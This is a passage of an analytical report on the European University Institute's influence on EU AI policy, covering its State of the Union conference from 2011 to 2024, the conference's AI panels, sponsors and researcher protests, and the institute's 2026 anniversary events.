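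The brief is more convincing on the problem than on the remedy. Cantero Gamito argues that no policy can prioritise state sovereignty, individual autonomy and unrestricted innovation at the same time, yet her recommendations pursue some of each. She could reply that innovation with conditions attached is not unrestricted. But she does not estimate the cost of the computing capacity or explain how the EU should respond if the United States retaliates against stricter enforcement, a threat she mentions.

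The Commission was already moving towards industrial policy when the brief appeared. Four months earlier, it had published its AI Continent Action Plan, which coordinates investment in AI. Cantero Gamito discusses the plan in the brief. The Commission later proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, which went against her advice on enforcement.

Her brief is also some evidence that people at the school can criticise the EU. She writes that the EU lacks the capacity to enforce its digital laws and, "more critically", the political will. But to fix this she recommends more EU spending and new EU expert bodies, and a school like hers could benefit from both.

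Cantero Gamito also moderated a roundtable for the school's Policy Leader Fellows. In its announcement, the European University Institute (EUI) asked how universities can support democratic responses to AI, and said the aim was to raise questions rather than give definitive answers. The EUI held a debate with the Commission in April 2026, but it led to no known change to the AI Act.

There is no public sign that the school's staff helped draft the technical standards that support the Act, the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, or the Commission's proposed amendments. The school's closest link to the code is Stanford's Marietje Schaake, who co-designed its 2021 AI course and chaired one of the code's four working groups.

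## The State of the Union conference, 2011 to 2024

Many more EU leaders came to the European University Institute (EUI) for its State of the Union conference than for any of its meetings on AI. The conference took place in Florence every May from 2011 to 2024, except in 2020, when it was online. It is easily confused with the speech of the same name that the Commission President gives to Parliament each September. The EUI advertised a public screening of that speech in 2025, the year after its last conference.

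The conference belonged to the whole institute, not to the school. According to the EUI's *The State of the Union 2011-2024*, the institute founded it to get more media attention for its research. A scientific committee of academics from across the EUI oversaw the quality of the sessions, and the organisers put panels together with outside partners. In 2024 the first day was at the Badia Fiesolana, the former abbey where the EUI has its seat, and the second was at Florence's city hall.

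Anyone could watch the public sessions online, but speakers also met in private. The EUI's brochure *The State of the Union* advertises bilateral meetings as a chance for senior guests to exchange political views and establish "diplomatic relations". An official is more likely to change position in such a meeting than on stage, but there is no public list of who met whom or what they discussed.

The conference had about 1,200 speakers over 14 editions. The EUI counts more than 37 heads of state or government and more than 443 EU representatives, so over a third of the speakers seem to have represented the EU. Speakers included Ursula von der Leyen as Commission President, and Mario Draghi and Christine Lagarde as presidents of the European Central Bank.

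The EUI's figure of 149,000 participants includes about 116,700 who took part online and 21,000 who came to the open days, when the public could tour a villa and the EU's historical archives. Only about 10,850 people attended the conference itself in person, an average of fewer than 800 a year.

### The candidates' debates

The conference played its most direct role in EU politics on 9 May 2014 and 2 May 2019, when candidates for Commission President debated there two to three weeks before European elections. National leaders nominate the Commission President, and the European Parliament then votes on the nominee. Since 2014, the main European parties have each named a lead candidate before the election, hoping that national leaders will nominate the candidate whose party does best.

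In 2014 national leaders nominated Jean-Claude Juncker, whose party had won the most seats. In 2019 they passed over all the lead candidates and chose von der Leyen, who had not campaigned for the job. Florence hosted only one of several debates in each campaign, so it probably had little effect on voters. The debates did give some publicity to the idea that voters should have a say in who runs the Commission.

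### AI on the programme

The 2021 conference opened about two weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The EUI's short notes on the 2021 and 2022 conferences do not mention AI, although the 2022 programme had 43 sessions and some may have covered it.

The 2023 programme included a session called "Responsible Artificial Intelligence: Can Europe be a Global Leader?" The advertised speakers included Nadia Calviño, Spain's deputy prime minister and minister for digital affairs. She was a timely choice because Parliament's committees were to vote on the AI Act a week later and Spain's Council presidency would begin in July. Her ministry also helped fund Innerarity's Chair.

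Researchers who had hoped to meet Calviño said she did not come in person. The EUI's *The State of the Union 2023* lists her among the speakers, so she may have joined by video. The same page names Dita Charanzová, a vice-president of Parliament, but neither of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei. But it names only nine of the 134 speakers, so other legislators may have been there. No amendment to the Act is known to have resulted from the session.

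In 2024 the conference held two panels on generative AI, both on 23 May. The Council had given the AI Act its final approval two days earlier, so the discussions could not change its text.

The first part of *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (Alaily, Gianella and colleagues, 2024) covered the technology and its markets, including investment, computing power, skilled staff, and whether large platforms would dominate. Three of the four speakers worked for companies with a stake in that last question: Rima Alaily (Microsoft), Sandro Gianella (OpenAI) and Marco Pancini (Meta). The fourth was Roberto Navigli, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome.

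Navigli also spoke on the second panel, about regulation, with the American law professor Orly Lobel and Paul Nemitz, the Commission adviser who had attended the school's policy dialogue a year before. According to its abstract, the panel was to discuss how to regulate generative AI while still supporting innovation (Lobel, Navigli and Nemitz, 2024). The abstract lists data protection, intellectual property, fundamental rights and "the AI Act provisions on general purpose AI". These provisions require companies that make general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Companies that make the most capable models have further duties.

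The EUI published the panel's abstract and an hour-long video, but the entry in its repository contains no conclusions or recommendations on general-purpose models. In May 2024 the Commission had yet to work out how companies should comply with the rules for these models in practice, so the panel could still have influenced the later guidance, but there is no sign that it did.

The law professors Petit and Sartor, who had both spoken at the AIDA hearing, organised and moderated the panel with their colleague Francisco de Abreu Duarte. A week after the conference, the school held its own policy dialogue on AI, also with outside guests.

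### Who paid, and who protested

More than 150 organisations were partners of the conference over the years. Some gave money, and partners also helped with promotion and planning. The EUI's *The State of the Union 2024* lists "AI and blockchain regulation" among the subjects, and Microsoft, Meta and the cryptocurrency company Ripple among the partners. Parliament and the European Investment Bank were partners too, as were many small Tuscan makers of products such as biscuits, coffee and olive oil.

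Some partners influenced the programme. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, presented several events at the 2024 conference. It is not known whether Microsoft or Meta had a similar role in the panel on AI markets, which law professors at the EUI organised. The scientific committee was also meant to protect academic standards. Even so, two partners had employees on a panel about the power of companies like theirs, and the only other speakers were a competitor's employee and a computer scientist. An economist or a competition official would have made the panel more balanced.

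Some doctoral researchers at the EUI thought the conference should not take place there. On 28 April 2023, a week before that year's edition, they held an "Alternative State of the Union" in the library garden. People from outside the EU described their experiences of Europe, and then groups discussed climate, migration and trade unions. AltSOU's *Statement by PhD researchers at the EUI* (2023) called the official conference "opaque" and "top-down", and complained about its cost at a time of budget cuts. It also asked, "What are the concrete outcomes of these debates and how do they influence policy?"

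This was a fair question, and it cannot be answered from the EUI's published figures, which cover speakers, viewers and press reports but not decisions or laws. A defender of the conference could reply that academics and officials need to know each other before they can work together, and that this benefit is hard to measure, but the same argument would justify almost any well-attended event.

The conference itself led to a second dispute, on 4 May 2023. Five researchers on Spanish grants stood in the cloister with posters asking for a living wage and better access to healthcare. They had planned to give Calviño a report on their conditions. The EUI Researchers' Union Board wrote in *Open letter regarding the State of the Union 2023 at the EUI* (2023) that police officers demanded the researchers' identity papers, and that a plainclothes officer followed a researcher from outside the EU to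 her desk and photographed her card. The board accused the police of racial profiling and asked the EUI for an explanation.

The EUI told Brussels Signal, which published *Top EU research university sees explosion in anti-EU students*, that its code on freedom of expression left researchers free to organise events like the alternative one. Its known reply did not address the police. The article also reported unease about corporate partners, including the drug and chemicals company Bayer, which had partnered on a side event that year. The headline exaggerates, since the article puts the protesters in the "dozens" and calls them a minority.

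By 2024 the institute was more welcoming. The second alternative event drew over 200 people, according to the EUI's *Activity Report 2024*. Patrizia Nanz, who had become EUI president that March, opened it on 20 May and the official conference three days later. Researchers and students protested peacefully there against both the conference and the war in Gaza. According to the institute's own account, published by CIVICA, a university alliance that includes the EUI, the EUI invited the protesters to voice their concerns and give feedback on future events.

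### Why the series stopped

The 2024 conference was the last. The EUI held none in 2025 or 2026, and its website now dates the series "2011-2024". The institute has not publicly given a reason or said whether the conference could return.

The decision to close the conference may have come after the 2024 edition. In her opening speech that year, Nanz said the conference could become a platform for dialogue between generations, which sounds more like a plan to reform it than to close it. The brochure celebrating all 14 editions also still contains an invitation for organisations to become partners.

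A change of priorities under Nanz is the most likely explanation. She began work on a new strategy for the institute in 2024, and the EUI says it will explore "new formats of public engagement" under this strategy. The budget cuts that researchers mentioned and the protests may also have contributed.

Press coverage had also fallen. The EUI counts more than 5,900 articles and video reports over the whole series, but only about 900 from 2020 onwards. That is an average of roughly 550 for each of the first nine editions and 180 for each of the last five. The pandemic explains some of the drop, and the EUI may have changed how it counts, but the conference was apparently serving its original purpose less well.

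EU leaders continued to visit the EUI without the conference. In May 2025, when it would normally have taken place, the EUI scheduled a public speech by António Costa, the President of the European Council, under the title *President António Costa addresses Europe's security amidst growing geopolitical uncertainty* (2025).

### The anniversary in May 2026

The EUI held events from 7 to 9 May 2026 to celebrate 50 years since its first students arrived. Costa and Roberta Metsola, the President of Parliament, spoke at the opening ceremony in a Florence theatre. According to Parliament's summary of Metsola's speech, *Europe needs a new ambition*, Europe has the talent, the drive and a roadmap but lacks ambition. The summary does not mention AI.

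On the same day, ministers and other representatives of the EUI's member states approved the EUI's *Florence Declaration on Universities and Europe's Future* (2026). They renewed their support for the institute and called for a European debate on the role of universities. The debate is meant to contribute to a May 2027 conference of the Bologna Process, through which European countries make their degrees comparable. The declaration does not mention AI either, and it contains no funding commitments.

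On 8 May the EUI held the first EUIdeas, a one-day research festival. The EUI's *Final Report* on the anniversary calls EUIdeas the institute's "new flagship event" but does not say it replaced the conference. The two events had similar in-person attendance but were otherwise quite different.

| | Conference, May 2024 | EUIdeas, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 150 | 97 |
| Sessions | 30 | 15 |
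| Attendance in person | Over 850 | 817 |
| Online audience | About 11,000 participants | 1,119 views |

Of the 97 speakers at EUIdeas, 75 came from academic institutions and only seven from EU institutions. The festival gave researchers more of a voice, as the protesters had wanted, but fewer chances to speak to people who make EU law.

Advance publicity for the anniversary, shared by IPPA (2026), an association of public policy scholars, listed AI among the "defining challenges and opportunities of our time", but only one of the 15 sessions was about AI. The EUI (2026) programme describes that session, "AI and the future of knowledge", as a debate in which the audience voted between opposing claims about the future of academic work. De Abreu Duarte ran it with Thomas Streinz, another EUI law scholar, and a *Financial Times* journalist moderated. The programme lists no EU official among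 the session's leaders, and its description of the session does not mention the AI Act.
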